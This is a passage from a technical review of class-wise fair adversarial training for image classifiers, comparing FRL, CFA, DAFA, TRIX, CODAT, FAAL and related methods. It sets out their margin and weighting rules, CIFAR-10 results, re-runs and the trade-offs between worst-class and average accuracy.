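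## Later rules for setting class weights and training margins

FRL gives a class with high boundary error a larger training margin and takes the extra loss weight for weak classes equally from all the other classes. Some later methods instead give hard classes smaller margins, and some take the weight mainly from the classes that the network confuses with the weak class.

### Smaller margins for hard classes

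Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CFA*, adjust margins in the opposite direction from FRL. After each epoch, they set the margin of class k to

$$\epsilon_k\leftarrow(\lambda_1+t_k)\,\epsilon$$

where ε is the usual 8/255 and t_k is the share of the class's training images that the network classified correctly under attack in the last epoch. The constant λ₁ is 0.5 for PGD training and 0.3 for TRADES. With λ₁ = 0.5, a class with 30% training accuracy gets a margin of 6.4/255, and a class with 70% gets 9.6/255. In practice, bird, cat, deer and dog got margins below 8/255, while the easy classes got larger ones.

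The rule corrects itself because a smaller margin raises t_k, which raises the next margin. Suppose the network classifies 35% of cats correctly at a margin of 8/255, and this accuracy rises by 5 percentage points for each 1/255 cut from the margin. The first update lowers the margin to 6.8/255, the second raises it to about 7.3/255, and later updates bring it close to 7.1/255. BAT's early stopping also gives hard classes weaker attacks on average, but it adjusts the attack for each image separately.

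Wei and colleagues trained eight networks with PGD at margins from 2/255 to 16/255 and attacked all of them at 8/255. Between epochs 101 and 120, when robust accuracy was at its best, larger training margins made the easy classes more robust, but bird, cat and deer became less robust once the margin exceeded 8/255. Between epochs 181 and 200, larger margins helped every class.

Robust overfitting explains the difference. Late in training, a network keeps improving on attacked training images while its robust accuracy on test images falls. Under AutoAttack, the worst-class accuracy of ordinary PGD training fell from 20.1% at the best checkpoint to 15.5% at the last. Larger margins reduce this overfitting, which is how Wei and colleagues explain FRL's success with them. Their own comparison fits this explanation. At the best checkpoints, CFA combined with TRADES had a worst-class accuracy of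 26.5% and FRL had 25.4%, but at the last checkpoints FRL led by 23.1% to 21.5%.

They also give a theoretical example with two classes. It has one strong cue that an attack cannot change, which matches the label 85% of the time for the easy class and 70% for the hard one. As in the earlier example with weak and strong cues, a larger training margin makes the classifier rely more on the strong cue, which here is less reliable for the hard class.

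If a single weak cue averages 0.4 for one class and −0.4 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and the test attack shifts it by 0.8, their formulas give the following accuracies in percent.

| Class | Clean, no attack in training | Clean, training margin 0.2 | Robust, no attack in training | Robust, training margin 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 84.7 | 85.0 | 74.7 | 84.7 |
| Hard | 72.0 | 70.1 | 62.0 | 69.8 |

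The hard class loses clean accuracy and gains some robustness, though less than the easy class. The theory therefore doesn't predict the fall in robustness observed in the experiment for bird, cat and deer.

Neither the example nor the experiment uses different margins for different classes. In the earlier example with deer and horses, giving only one class a larger margin helped that class. The evidence that large margins harm hard classes therefore does not rule out that a hard class could benefit from a larger margin than its neighbours.

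Used alone, the margin rule raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 20.1% to 22.8% for PGD training, from 21.7% to 22.5% for TRADES, and from 17.2% to 18.9% for Friendly Adversarial Training. These gains are smaller than some ordinary fluctuations between epochs. In one run of PGD training, worst-class accuracy was 23.5% at epoch 108 and 28.1% at epoch 110, while overall robust accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

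CFA reduces such fluctuations by averaging the network's weights over many checkpoints, leaving out any whose worst-class robust accuracy on validation images is below 20%. This averaging may matter more than the margins. In a later re-run with TRADES, CFA's class-specific settings raised worst-class accuracy from 20.4% to 22.6%. Adding ordinary weight averaging raised it to 23.2%, and leaving out the checkpoints with low worst-class accuracy raised it to 27.6%.

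Work on individual images also suggests that some training examples are too hard to fit. In 2026, Lee and colleagues found that regularising hard examples improved robustness on both the five easier and the five harder classes of CIFAR-10, but this doesn't show that every image in a hard class needs a smaller margin.

### When larger margins help

In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), who did that re-run of CFA, return to larger margins for hard classes. They trained networks only to tell birds from cats, gave the two classes different margins, and tested both at 6/255. The class with the larger training margin had higher clean and robust accuracy, with both TRADES and PGD training.

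With ten classes, the result depended on the training loss. The next table compares CFA's margin rule with DAFA's, each applied without the rest of its method. It shows worst-class accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack for CFA and a similar adaptive attack for DAFA.

| Training loss | Margin rule | Hard classes get | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | CFA | smaller margins | 20.1 | 22.8 |
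| PGD | DAFA | larger margins | 18.3 | 15.2 |
| TRADES | CFA | smaller margins | 21.7 | 22.5 |
| TRADES | DAFA | larger margins | 21.3 | 23.6 |

Under PGD training, smaller margins for hard classes worked better in both experiments. Under TRADES, both smaller and larger margins helped, and the larger ones helped more. The TRADES gains are about the size of the variation between runs, but DAFA's margins also raised worst-class accuracy on the wider WRN28, from 26.2% to 28.8%.

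Lee and colleagues suggest that the results differ because PGD training uses only attacked images, while TRADES also trains on clean ones. With PGD, a large margin for cat leaves little training signal near the original photographs, so the model can assign that region to a third class. In their PGD experiment, the larger margins cut worst-class clean accuracy from 64.6% to 54.9%. In TRADES, training on the clean image keeps the region around it assigned to the right class. A two-class problem has no third class, which would explain why larger margins worked there even with PGD.

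To check this, they changed PGD training to use random points between each clean image and its attacked version. Larger margins for hard classes then raised worst-class robust accuracy by about 2 points. This supports the explanation, although the worst class still reached only 16.4%.

FRL trains with the TRADES losses, so its larger margins fall under the favourable case. The two margin rules also conflict less than they appear to. CFA lowers the margins of bird, cat, deer and dog together, which makes all four easier to fit but gives none much advantage over the others. DAFA changes margins mainly between similar classes, which moves the boundaries between them.

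### Taking weight from similar classes

DAFA is based on the observation that a network under attack mostly misclassifies cats as other animals rather than as cars or ships. Lee and colleagues trained one network on cat, bird, deer, dog and horse, and another on the same cat images with plane, car, ship and truck. Cat had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second.

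They also trained networks to distinguish birds from one other class at a time: deer, horse or truck, listed from nearest to farthest from bird in a robust network. Bird accuracy rose in that order, and the accuracy gap between the two classes shrank.

These experiments show that a class's difficulty depends on its distance from other classes as well as on its spread, which is the cause given in the theory of Xu and colleagues. The earlier Gaussian example shows the effect of distance when the spreads stay fixed. With centres at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), variances of 2 and 1, and an attack of 0.5, DAFA's formulas give robust errors of 4.7% for the wide class and 3.1% for the compact one. Moving the compact class to (−3, −3) lowers them to 1.1% and 0.8%. The gap falls from 1.6 points to 0.4, but the wide class's error is still about one and a half times the compact class's.

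Lee and colleagues found that robust accuracy across the ten CIFAR-10 classes rose with a class's average distance from the others, but they found no such link with spread. But they measured distances inside the trained network, which tends to place a class far from the rest when it classifies that class well. The experiments with different sets of classes are stronger evidence because they change a class's neighbours directly.

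If a hard class lies between a near and a distant neighbour, moving its boundary with the near one usually adds less error to the neighbour for the same reduction in the hard class's error. Suppose three classes have normal distributions along a line, each with a standard deviation of 1. The hard class is centred at 0, its near neighbour at 2 and its distant neighbour at −4, with boundaries halfway between the centres. Cutting the hard class's error by 2 points raises the near neighbour's error by 2.2 points if the near boundary moves, but raises the distant neighbour's error by 8.8 points if the far boundary moves instead.

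DAFA measures the similarity between classes with the network's predicted probabilities. It defines p_i(j) as the average probability the network gives to label j on attacked training images of class i. For example, if the network gives "dog" an average probability of 45% on attacked cat images, then p_cat(dog) = 0.45. The value p_i(i) is the average probability of the correct label, and DAFA treats whichever of any two classes has the lower value as the harder one.

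For each pair in which i is harder than j, DAFA moves an amount λp_i(j)p_j(j) from the weight of j to the weight of i. More weight moves if the classes are similar or if class j is easy. Starting from 1, the weight of class i is therefore

$$W_i=1+\lambda\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\mathbf 1[p_i(i)<p_j(j)]\,p_i(j)p_j(j)-\mathbf 1[p_i(i)>p_j(j)]\,p_j(i)p_i(i)\Big)$$

where the symbol **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The same number scales both the natural loss and the margin:

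$$W_y\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le W_y\epsilon}\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The table below uses made-up probabilities for three classes. Each row describes attacked images of one true class, and the last two columns use λ = 1 and ε = 8/255.

| True class | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Probability of car | Weight | Training margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
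| Cat | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.34 | 10.7/255 |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 6.0/255 |
| Car | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 7.3/255 |

Cat gains 0.45 × 0.65 = 0.29 in weight from dog and 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 from car. Dog also gains 0.045 from car. Dog ends with the lowest weight although it is harder than car, whereas a rule based only on accuracy would give more weight to dog than to car. The weights average 1 because each transfer adds to one class what it subtracts from another.

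Dog could become the new worst class, and larger values of λ do seem to overcorrect. On CIFAR-10, worst-class robust accuracy rose from 26.1% at λ = 0.5 to 30.5% at λ = 1 and 32.0% at λ = 1.5, then fell to 29.3% at λ = 2. Worst-class clean accuracy fell throughout that range, from 69.1% to 62.2%.

DAFA computes the weights once, after 70 of 110 epochs, from predictions that training has already produced, so it adds little computing time. In extreme cases the formula could give an easy class a negative weight, so Lee and colleagues keep all weights above zero. FRL's algorithm, as printed, lacks this safeguard.

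### What DAFA gains

Lee and colleagues ran each method with three random seeds and averaged the last five epochs. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, worst-class robust accuracy was 21.3% for TRADES and 30.5% for DAFA. With the same training schedule, WAT reached 28.8%, CFA 27.0%, FRL 26.5% and BAT 17.6%. DAFA's average robust accuracy was within a percentage point of that of TRADES.

The loss weights alone raised worst-class robust accuracy to 28.1%, while the margins alone raised it to 23.6%. In PGD training, the weights raised worst-class robust accuracy from 18.3% to 25.5%, but adding DAFA's margins lowered it to 21.8%.

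Despite their dispute over margins, CFA and DAFA agree about the balance within a class. DAFA raises only the natural loss of a hard class and leaves the weight of its boundary loss alone. CFA lowers the boundary weight of hard classes outright, setting it to

$$\beta_k\leftarrow(\lambda_2+t_k)\,\beta$$

With λ₂ = 0.5 and β = 6, a class with 30% training accuracy gets a boundary weight of 4.8, and a class with 70% gets 7.2. This rule alone raised worst-class robust accuracy under TRADES from 21.7% to 23.5%. Wei and colleagues had found that a larger boundary weight greatly lowers hard classes' clean accuracy and improves their robustness only a little, which matches Xu and colleagues' experiment with deer. Unlike FRL, both methods therefore avoid giving weak classes extra boundary weight.

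DAFA improved the worst class less on other datasets. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs with only 5,000 training images, robust accuracy for the worst class rose from 7.7% to 10.7%. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 1.3% to 2.3%, a gain of one correctly classified test image.

The similarity measure's contribution is uncertain. Lee and colleagues tried a measure based on the network's internal features, which gave 29.6% on CIFAR-10, and a version that measures similarity from the easier class's images, which gave 30.2%. Because both still use similarity, a better control would base the weights on difficulty alone and keep the rest of DAFA unchanged. WAT, which ignores similarity, came within 2 points of DAFA for the worst class, although it reduced average robustness more.

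### Different attacks for strong and weak classes

Medi, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *TRIX*, keep DAFA's formula for weights and margins but vary the type of attack. Classes with above-average weight get the usual untargeted attack. The others get a targeted attack towards a randomly chosen wrong label, which is usually weaker. Weak classes therefore usually face a stronger type of attack as well as a larger margin.

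The same researchers had used targeted attacks for every class in FAIR-TAT. In the newer TRIX experiments, a TRADES variant with only targeted attacks did worse than ordinary TRADES on weak classes such as cat and dog, and slightly better on some strong ones. TRIX therefore combines targeted and untargeted attacks.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, worst-class accuracy under a strong adaptive attack was 30.2% for DAFA and 32.7% for TRIX. The difference was smaller on a PreAct ResNet-18, where DAFA reached 30.3% and TRIX 31.0%. A separate test under PGD shows how much the mixed attacks add to worst-class accuracy.

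| Class settings | Untargeted attacks only | Mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal loss weights and margins | 26.8 | 28.2 |
| Equal loss weights, different margins | 31.2 | 30.7 |
| Different loss weights and margins | 36.5 | 38.9 |

The mixed attacks helped in two comparisons and slightly hurt in the third. Most of the improvement over TRADES comes from DAFA's weights and margins. The first column is further evidence that larger margins can help hard classes under TRADES.

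### Weights derived from a worst case

Zhi and colleagues object that most class weights come from heuristics or intuition. These methods also compute the weights in one step and train the network in another, so the two steps may serve different goals. FRL's fixed update rates, CFA's constants and DAFA's transfer formula all fit this description.

Their alternative, CODAT, chooses the weights that make the current loss as high as possible, within a limit on how far they may depart from equal weights. The limit η applies to the χ²-divergence, which for K classes is K times the sum of squared differences between the weights and 1/K. If R_k is the loss of class k under attack, R̄ the mean over classes and s their standard deviation, the solution is

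$$w_k=\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\sqrt{\eta}\,\frac{R_k-\bar R}{s}\right)$$

Substituting these weights into the training problem gives a single objective, R̄ + √η·s. Training can minimise this directly, without a separate update for the weights. The objective resembles the variance penalty in Fairly Adversarial Training, but that penalty gives the weak classes less extra weight as the gap closes. Here, if every class's distance from the mean halves, the weights stay the same because the standard deviation halves too.

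Zhi and colleagues require weights of at least zero, but the formula can give a negative weight to a class whose loss is far below the mean. If the robust errors of the 2021 network are used in place of losses, cat gets a weight of 0.20 and car gets 0.03 at η = 0.3. At η = 0.8, cat gets 0.26 and car gets −0.02. Zhi and colleagues use η = 0.3 for a ResNet-18 and η = 0.8 for a WideResNet-34-10. Choosing η by trial also leaves an important setting to judgement.

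Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 reached a worst-class accuracy of 32.3% with CODAT, 30.9% with WAT and 26.4% with FRL. CODAT's lead over WAT is about one standard error for a class of 1,000 test images. The lead was larger on the WideResNet (33.4% against 30.3%) and on SVHN (38.6% against 33.3%). The comparison includes neither CFA nor DAFA. CODAT does not account for which classes look alike, so a direct comparison with DAFA would help show whether similarity matters for setting weights.

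## What fairness costs in average clean and robust accuracy

The comparisons so far mostly ranked methods by worst-class accuracy. A fairness method can also lower average accuracy, on clean images or under attack. Measuring this loss requires a baseline, ideally the same network trained the same way without the fairness rule. Dividing the rise in worst-class accuracy by the fall in average accuracy gives the worst-class points gained per average point lost. If worst-class accuracy rises from 20% to 30% while average accuracy falls from 50% to 48%, the ratio is 5.

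The ratio means little when the loss is close to zero. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, an average accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of half a point, so when the measured loss is 0.1 points, the true change could easily be a gain.

Zhi and colleagues propose another measure, the fairness elasticity coefficient. It is *e* raised to the power of Li and Liu's score, which is the worst class's relative gain minus the average's relative loss, so the two measures always rank methods in the same order. Both exaggerate gains from a very low starting point. BAT's coefficient on CIFAR-100 under PGD is 3.25, higher than any method's on CIFAR-10, because its worst-class accuracy rose from 2% to 4%, a difference of two test images.

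### The choice of baseline

In Zhi and colleagues' own experiments, how much average accuracy FRL loses depends mostly on the baseline. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, FRL with both reweighting and remargining had an average accuracy of 46.1% under AutoAttack and a worst-class accuracy of 26.4%. PGD training had 47.0% and 18.8%, so FRL gained 8.3 worst-class points for each average point it lost. Compared with TRADES, which had 49.5% and 24.5%, FRL gained only 0.6 worst-class points per average point lost. FRL's average clean accuracy was 0.3 points below that of PGD training but 1.1 points above that of TRADES.

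Comparing FRL with either baseline does not isolate the effect of the fairness rule. FRL builds on TRADES at 1/λ = 1, but Zhi and colleagues trained their TRADES baseline at 1/λ = 6, which favours robustness. This difference may account for some of the 3.4 points that FRL lost against TRADES.

In distillation, a small network learns from the predicted probabilities of a larger robust one. Here too, whether fairness appears to lower average accuracy depends on the baseline. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* makes the larger network's probabilities sharper for hard classes and flatter for easy ones. With a ResNet-18, this method beat TRADES under AutoAttack by 2.1 points on average and 5.1 in the worst class. Compared with RSLAD, an ordinary distillation method, it gained 5.5 points in the worst class but lost 1.0 on average.

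### Re-runs of FRL

Sun and colleagues re-ran FRL and concluded that it makes classes more equal by lowering the accuracy of the stronger ones. In their re-run, the combined method with a 5-point tolerance had a worst-class robust error of 80.6%, whereas the 2021 paper reports 69.5%. Their own PGD-trained network had 81.2%, so FRL hardly helped the weakest class.

Other teams got much better results. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, not the TRADES team) applied FRL's public code to several robust networks. The next table compares re-runs of the same FRL variant on CIFAR-10, all with a ResNet-18 or PreAct-ResNet18. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-class accuracy, in percent.

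| Experiment | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, original | 83.0 / 73.2 | 47.3 / 30.5 | – |
| Sun and colleagues | 85.2 / 73.1 | 46.5 / 19.4 | – |
| Zhi and colleagues | 83.5 / 71.1 | 48.7 / 30.6 | 46.1 / 26.4 |
| *Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* | 82.3 / 64.6 | 49.1 / 31.7 | 46.5 / 28.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, from PGD training | 80.9 / 72.2 | 48.2 / 34.2 | 44.5 / 30.7 |
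| Zhang and colleagues, from TRADES | 80.7 / 67.8 | 48.2 / 34.7 | 44.6 / 28.3 |

In every re-run except Sun and colleagues', FRL's worst-class accuracy under PGD matched or exceeded the original 30.5%. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence that FRL mostly levels down.

The re-run's worst natural error, 26.9%, is almost the same as the original 26.8%. But its worst boundary error was 53.7%, compared with 44.5% in the original, so remargining seems to have done little in the re-run. The public code cannot fully explain this gap, since other teams used it too. The starting network or the choice of checkpoint may have mattered. Chance probably mattered too, because raising the tolerance from 5 points to 7, which should have almost no effect, lowered the worst-class robust error from 80.6% to 76.2%.

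The worst-class robust error of 80.6% may also be too high. It equals the worst natural error plus the worst boundary error, which is correct only if the same class was worst on both. If different classes were worst, the true error was lower. The 76.2% at the wider tolerance and BAT's own 70.3% are also sums of this kind.

On these small networks, FRL appears to give up a lot of average accuracy for its worst-class gains when compared with TRADES. In the three re-runs in the table that have AutoAttack results, it gains between 0.6 and 1.7 points of worst-class accuracy for each point of average accuracy lost. Lee and colleagues found a ratio of 1.3 under a similarly strong attack. Compared with PGD training, the ratio is at least 6, and in one re-run FRL lost no average accuracy.

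FRL did worse on datasets with fewer images per class. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered average accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points and raised the worst class from 1% to 2%, a gain of one correct test image. On STL-10, which has 500 training images per class, Lee and colleagues found that FRL lowered clean accuracy by 4.8 points on average and by 8.0 in the worst class. Robust accuracy fell by 1.7 points on average but rose by 1.0 in the worst class. Keeping FRL's 300 validation images per class would have left only 200 for training.

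### Starting from a stronger network

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned WRN-34-10 networks, which are much larger. One of their starting points used TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu, Xia and Wang proposed in 2020. AWP attacks the network's weights as well as its images:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|v\|\le\gamma\|\theta\|}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

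At each training step, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) shifts the weights by a small amount v that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies the resulting update to the original weights. Suppose two sets of weights both have a loss of 1.0, but a small shift raises the first loss to 1.1 and the second to 3.0. AWP steers training toward the first set. Weights whose loss rises little under small shifts tend to work better on new images, so AWP reduces robust overfitting.

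The experiments also included two later fairness methods:

- **FAAL** (Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning) computes new class weights for every training batch, choosing those that make the loss as high as possible within a set distance from equal weights. It judges a class by how far the strongest wrong label outscores the correct one on attacked images, and it needs no validation set.
- **Spectral regularisation**, from Jin and colleagues, adds a penalty on the largest singular value of the confusion matrix, a number that limits how high any one class's error can be. Because error counts have no useful gradient, training lowers a smooth measure of the same confusions.

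The table gives average and worst-class accuracy in percent for a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the points of worst-class accuracy gained per point of average accuracy lost under AutoAttack.

| Fine-tuning | Clean | AutoAttack | Gain per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start: TRADES** | 84.9 / 67.0 | 52.5 / 23.2 | – |
| FRL, tolerance 5 | 82.9 / 72.7 | 50.0 / 35.4 | 4.8 |
| FRL, tolerance 7 | 85.2 / 70.9 | 51.3 / 34.6 | 9.4 |
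| FAAL | 86.0 / 75.0 | 50.9 / 35.3 | 7.6 |
| FAAL with AWP | 85.4 / 72.9 | 52.5 / 35.4 | no clear loss |
| Spectral regularisation | – | 53.5 / 36.3 | no loss |
| **Start: TRADES with AWP** | 85.4 / 67.9 | 56.2 / 25.8 | – |
| FRL, tolerance 5 | 82.3 / 65.9 | 46.5 / 27.7 | 0.2 |
| FRL, tolerance 7 | 84.2 / 65.7 | 46.5 / 28.6 | 0.3 |
| FAAL | 87.0 / 76.3 | 49.9 / 30.6 | 0.8 |
| FAAL with AWP | 86.8 / 74.8 | 53.9 / 37.0 | 5.0 |
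| Spectral regularisation | – | 54.7 / 37.0 | 7.3 |

Jin and colleagues report the same FRL and FAAL results as Zhang and colleagues, to the last digit, so the two sets count as one re-run.

When FRL starts from the TRADES model with a 7-point tolerance, it gains more worst-class accuracy per point of average accuracy lost than FAAL without AWP, and its worst-class accuracy is only 0.7 points lower. When it starts from the AWP model, FRL loses almost 10 points of average accuracy to gain 2 or 3 points in the worst class.

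Much of that loss probably comes from removing AWP rather than from fairness. FRL fine-tunes with the ordinary TRADES losses, so the network can lose what it gained from AWP. From the same starting network, FAAL also lost 6.3 points without AWP, but only 2.3 with it. Fine-tuning that network without AWP and with equal class weights would test this directly, but Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test. Lee and colleagues kept AWP throughout when they combined it with DAFA on a ResNet-18. Worst-class robust accuracy rose from 20.7% to 28.3%, and average clean accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

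The ratio also depends on the attack. For FRL with a 5-point tolerance, starting from the AWP model, the ratio is 0.3 under PGD, 1.0 under CW and 0.2 under AutoAttack. It is higher under CW mainly because the worst class gained 7.5 points under that attack, versus 1.9 under AutoAttack.

Zhang and colleagues tried two more starting networks. When they started from a network trained with PGD, FRL's ratio was 1.6 with a 5-point tolerance and 2.6 with a 7-point tolerance, while FAAL's was 6.8. When they started from one trained with MART, a method that emphasises misclassified images, FRL's ratio was 5.5 with the 5-point tolerance and 2.6 with the 7-point tolerance, while FAAL's was 5.2. The better tolerance for FRL changes with the starting network, which suggests that noise accounts for some of these differences.

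### Costs in clean accuracy and on blurred images

FAAL's gains in clean accuracy may come largely from a change of training loss. Fine-tuning a TRADES-trained model with FAAL raised average clean accuracy by 1.0 point and worst-class clean accuracy by 8.0. FAAL uses the PGD training loss by default, and switching from TRADES to that loss usually raises clean accuracy and loses some robustness. When the starting model was PGD-trained, so the loss stayed the same, FAAL raised average clean accuracy by only 0.2 points and left the worst class unchanged.

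In a better-matched comparison in the supplement to *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, FAAL fine-tunes the TRADES network with the TRADES loss. Average clean accuracy fell by 1.1 points, while worst-class clean accuracy rose by 6.6. Under AutoAttack, average accuracy fell by 1.2 points and worst-class accuracy rose by 12.9, about 11 times the drop in the average.

The supplement also tests smaller networks on images with ordinary corruptions, such as noise and blur. Compared with TRADES, FAAL raised worst-class accuracy under Gaussian noise from 57.3% to 62.4% but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. Under motion blur, it lowered both worst-class accuracy, from 60.3% to 52.3%, and average accuracy, from 74.5% to 70.8%. CFA and WAT also did worse than TRADES there, with worst-class accuracies of 49.7% and 52.0%. Fairness under attack therefore does not guarantee fairness under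 other changes to the image.

### BAT and DAFA against matched baselines

Lee and colleagues provide some of the best-matched comparisons for BAT and DAFA. They trained TRADES on each fairness method's schedule and ran DAFA on those schedules too. The table shows changes from the matching TRADES network, in percentage points, for CIFAR-10 under a strong adaptive attack. The DAFA row uses BAT's schedule.

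| Method | Average clean | Worst clean | Average robust | Worst robust | Gain per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRL | +1.1 | +6.7 | −4.1 | +5.3 | 1.3 |
| BAT | +3.7 | +7.8 | −3.6 | −3.1 | no gain |
| WAT | −1.3 | +5.0 | −2.6 | +7.0 | 2.7 |
| CFA | −4.3 | −2.0 | +1.9 | +7.2 | no loss |
| DAFA | −0.9 | +1.7 | −0.9 | +8.7 | 9.3 |

BAT gains clean accuracy but loses robustness, which matches the other re-runs. DAFA has the largest worst-class gain under attack and only a small loss in average accuracy. The ratio of that gain to that loss was 11 on FRL's schedule and 17 on CFA's.

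CFA does not appear to lower average robust accuracy, but part of its gain comes from weight averaging, which alone raised the average robust accuracy of TRADES by 1.7 points. Compared with weight-averaged TRADES, CFA raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points on average and 5.5 points in the worst class, and it lowered average clean accuracy by 4.2 points. DAFA with weight averaging matched weight-averaged TRADES in average robust accuracy, raised worst-class robust accuracy by 7.8 points, and lowered average clean accuracy by 0.8 points.

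In the distillation paper's tests on MobileNet-v2, a small network for phones, DAFA again gained more worst-class accuracy than FRL for each point of average accuracy lost. Under AutoAttack, DAFA gained 5.9 worst-class points over TRADES and lost 0.8 on average, a ratio of 7. FRL gained slightly more, 6.3 points, but lost 2.7 on average, a ratio of 2.3.

### Training time

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned with FRL for 80 epochs and with FAAL for two. On a single graphics card with a PreAct-ResNet18, an epoch took 2.73 minutes with FRL and 2.69 with FAAL, so the full fine-tuning took about 3.6 hours with FRL and 5.4 minutes with FAAL. At the speed they measured for TRADES, 200 epochs from scratch would take almost nine hours. Jin and colleagues also used two epochs for spectral regularisation.

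FRL needs many epochs because its multipliers grow slowly. Suppose a class is 10 points over its limit and FRL updates once per epoch. Two epochs would raise that class's weight only from 0.10 to 0.109, even if no other class were over its limit. FAAL recomputes its weights for every batch, and its default limit lets a single class take up to about 57% of the total weight. Longer fine-tuning did not clearly help FAAL. Starting from the PGD-trained model, it reached a worst-class accuracy of 35.7% after two epochs and 34.9% after eight.

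The time saving applies only if a robust network already exists. For a network that has yet to be trained, DAFA is a reasonable choice because it adds little to the time of a full training run.

### Whether the easy classes have to pay

Sun and colleagues' per-class plot shows that FRL raises accuracy on the weak classes and lowers it on the others. Lee and colleagues describe earlier methods as holding back mostly the easy classes, which on CIFAR-10 are vehicles. DAFA holds back vehicles less and animals that resemble cats more, so some of the lost accuracy comes from classes that are already fairly weak.

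Average accuracies show how much the other classes must have lost, even without results for each class. Suppose the average over ten equal classes falls by L points while worst-class accuracy rises by G. The class that was worst at the start must have gained at least G, so the other nine lost, on average, at least

$$\frac{10L+G}{9}$$

points each. For FRL with a 5-point tolerance, this is 4.2 points from the TRADES start and 11.0 from the AWP start. For FAAL with AWP, it is 1.4 and 3.7. Even spectral regularisation, which raised average robust accuracy from the TRADES start, lowered the other nine classes by at least 0.4 points on average. Some of the nine may have improved, in which case the rest lost more.

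Even the better methods therefore make other classes less robust in these networks, but the best of them do so far less than FRL for a similar or larger gain in the worst class. FAAL makes the trade-off explicit: as Zhang and colleagues let its class weights move further from equal, worst-class robustness tended to rise and average robustness tended to fall.

If average accuracy rises when a method makes classes more equal, the baseline had room to improve. Other changes to training, such as weight averaging, might also raise average accuracy without making the classes more equal, so the rise does not show that fairness itself was achieved without lowering average accuracy.

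More training data has a larger effect. Jin and colleagues started from a WRN-28-10 that another team had trained with a million generated images. Before any fairness fine-tuning, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.0% on average and 33.8% in the worst class. FRL's best worst-class accuracy on the WRN-34-10 was only 1.6 points higher, and its average accuracy was 11 points lower. Spectral regularisation then raised the worst-class accuracy of the network trained with generated images to as much as 37.8% and lowered its average accuracy by 0.5 points.
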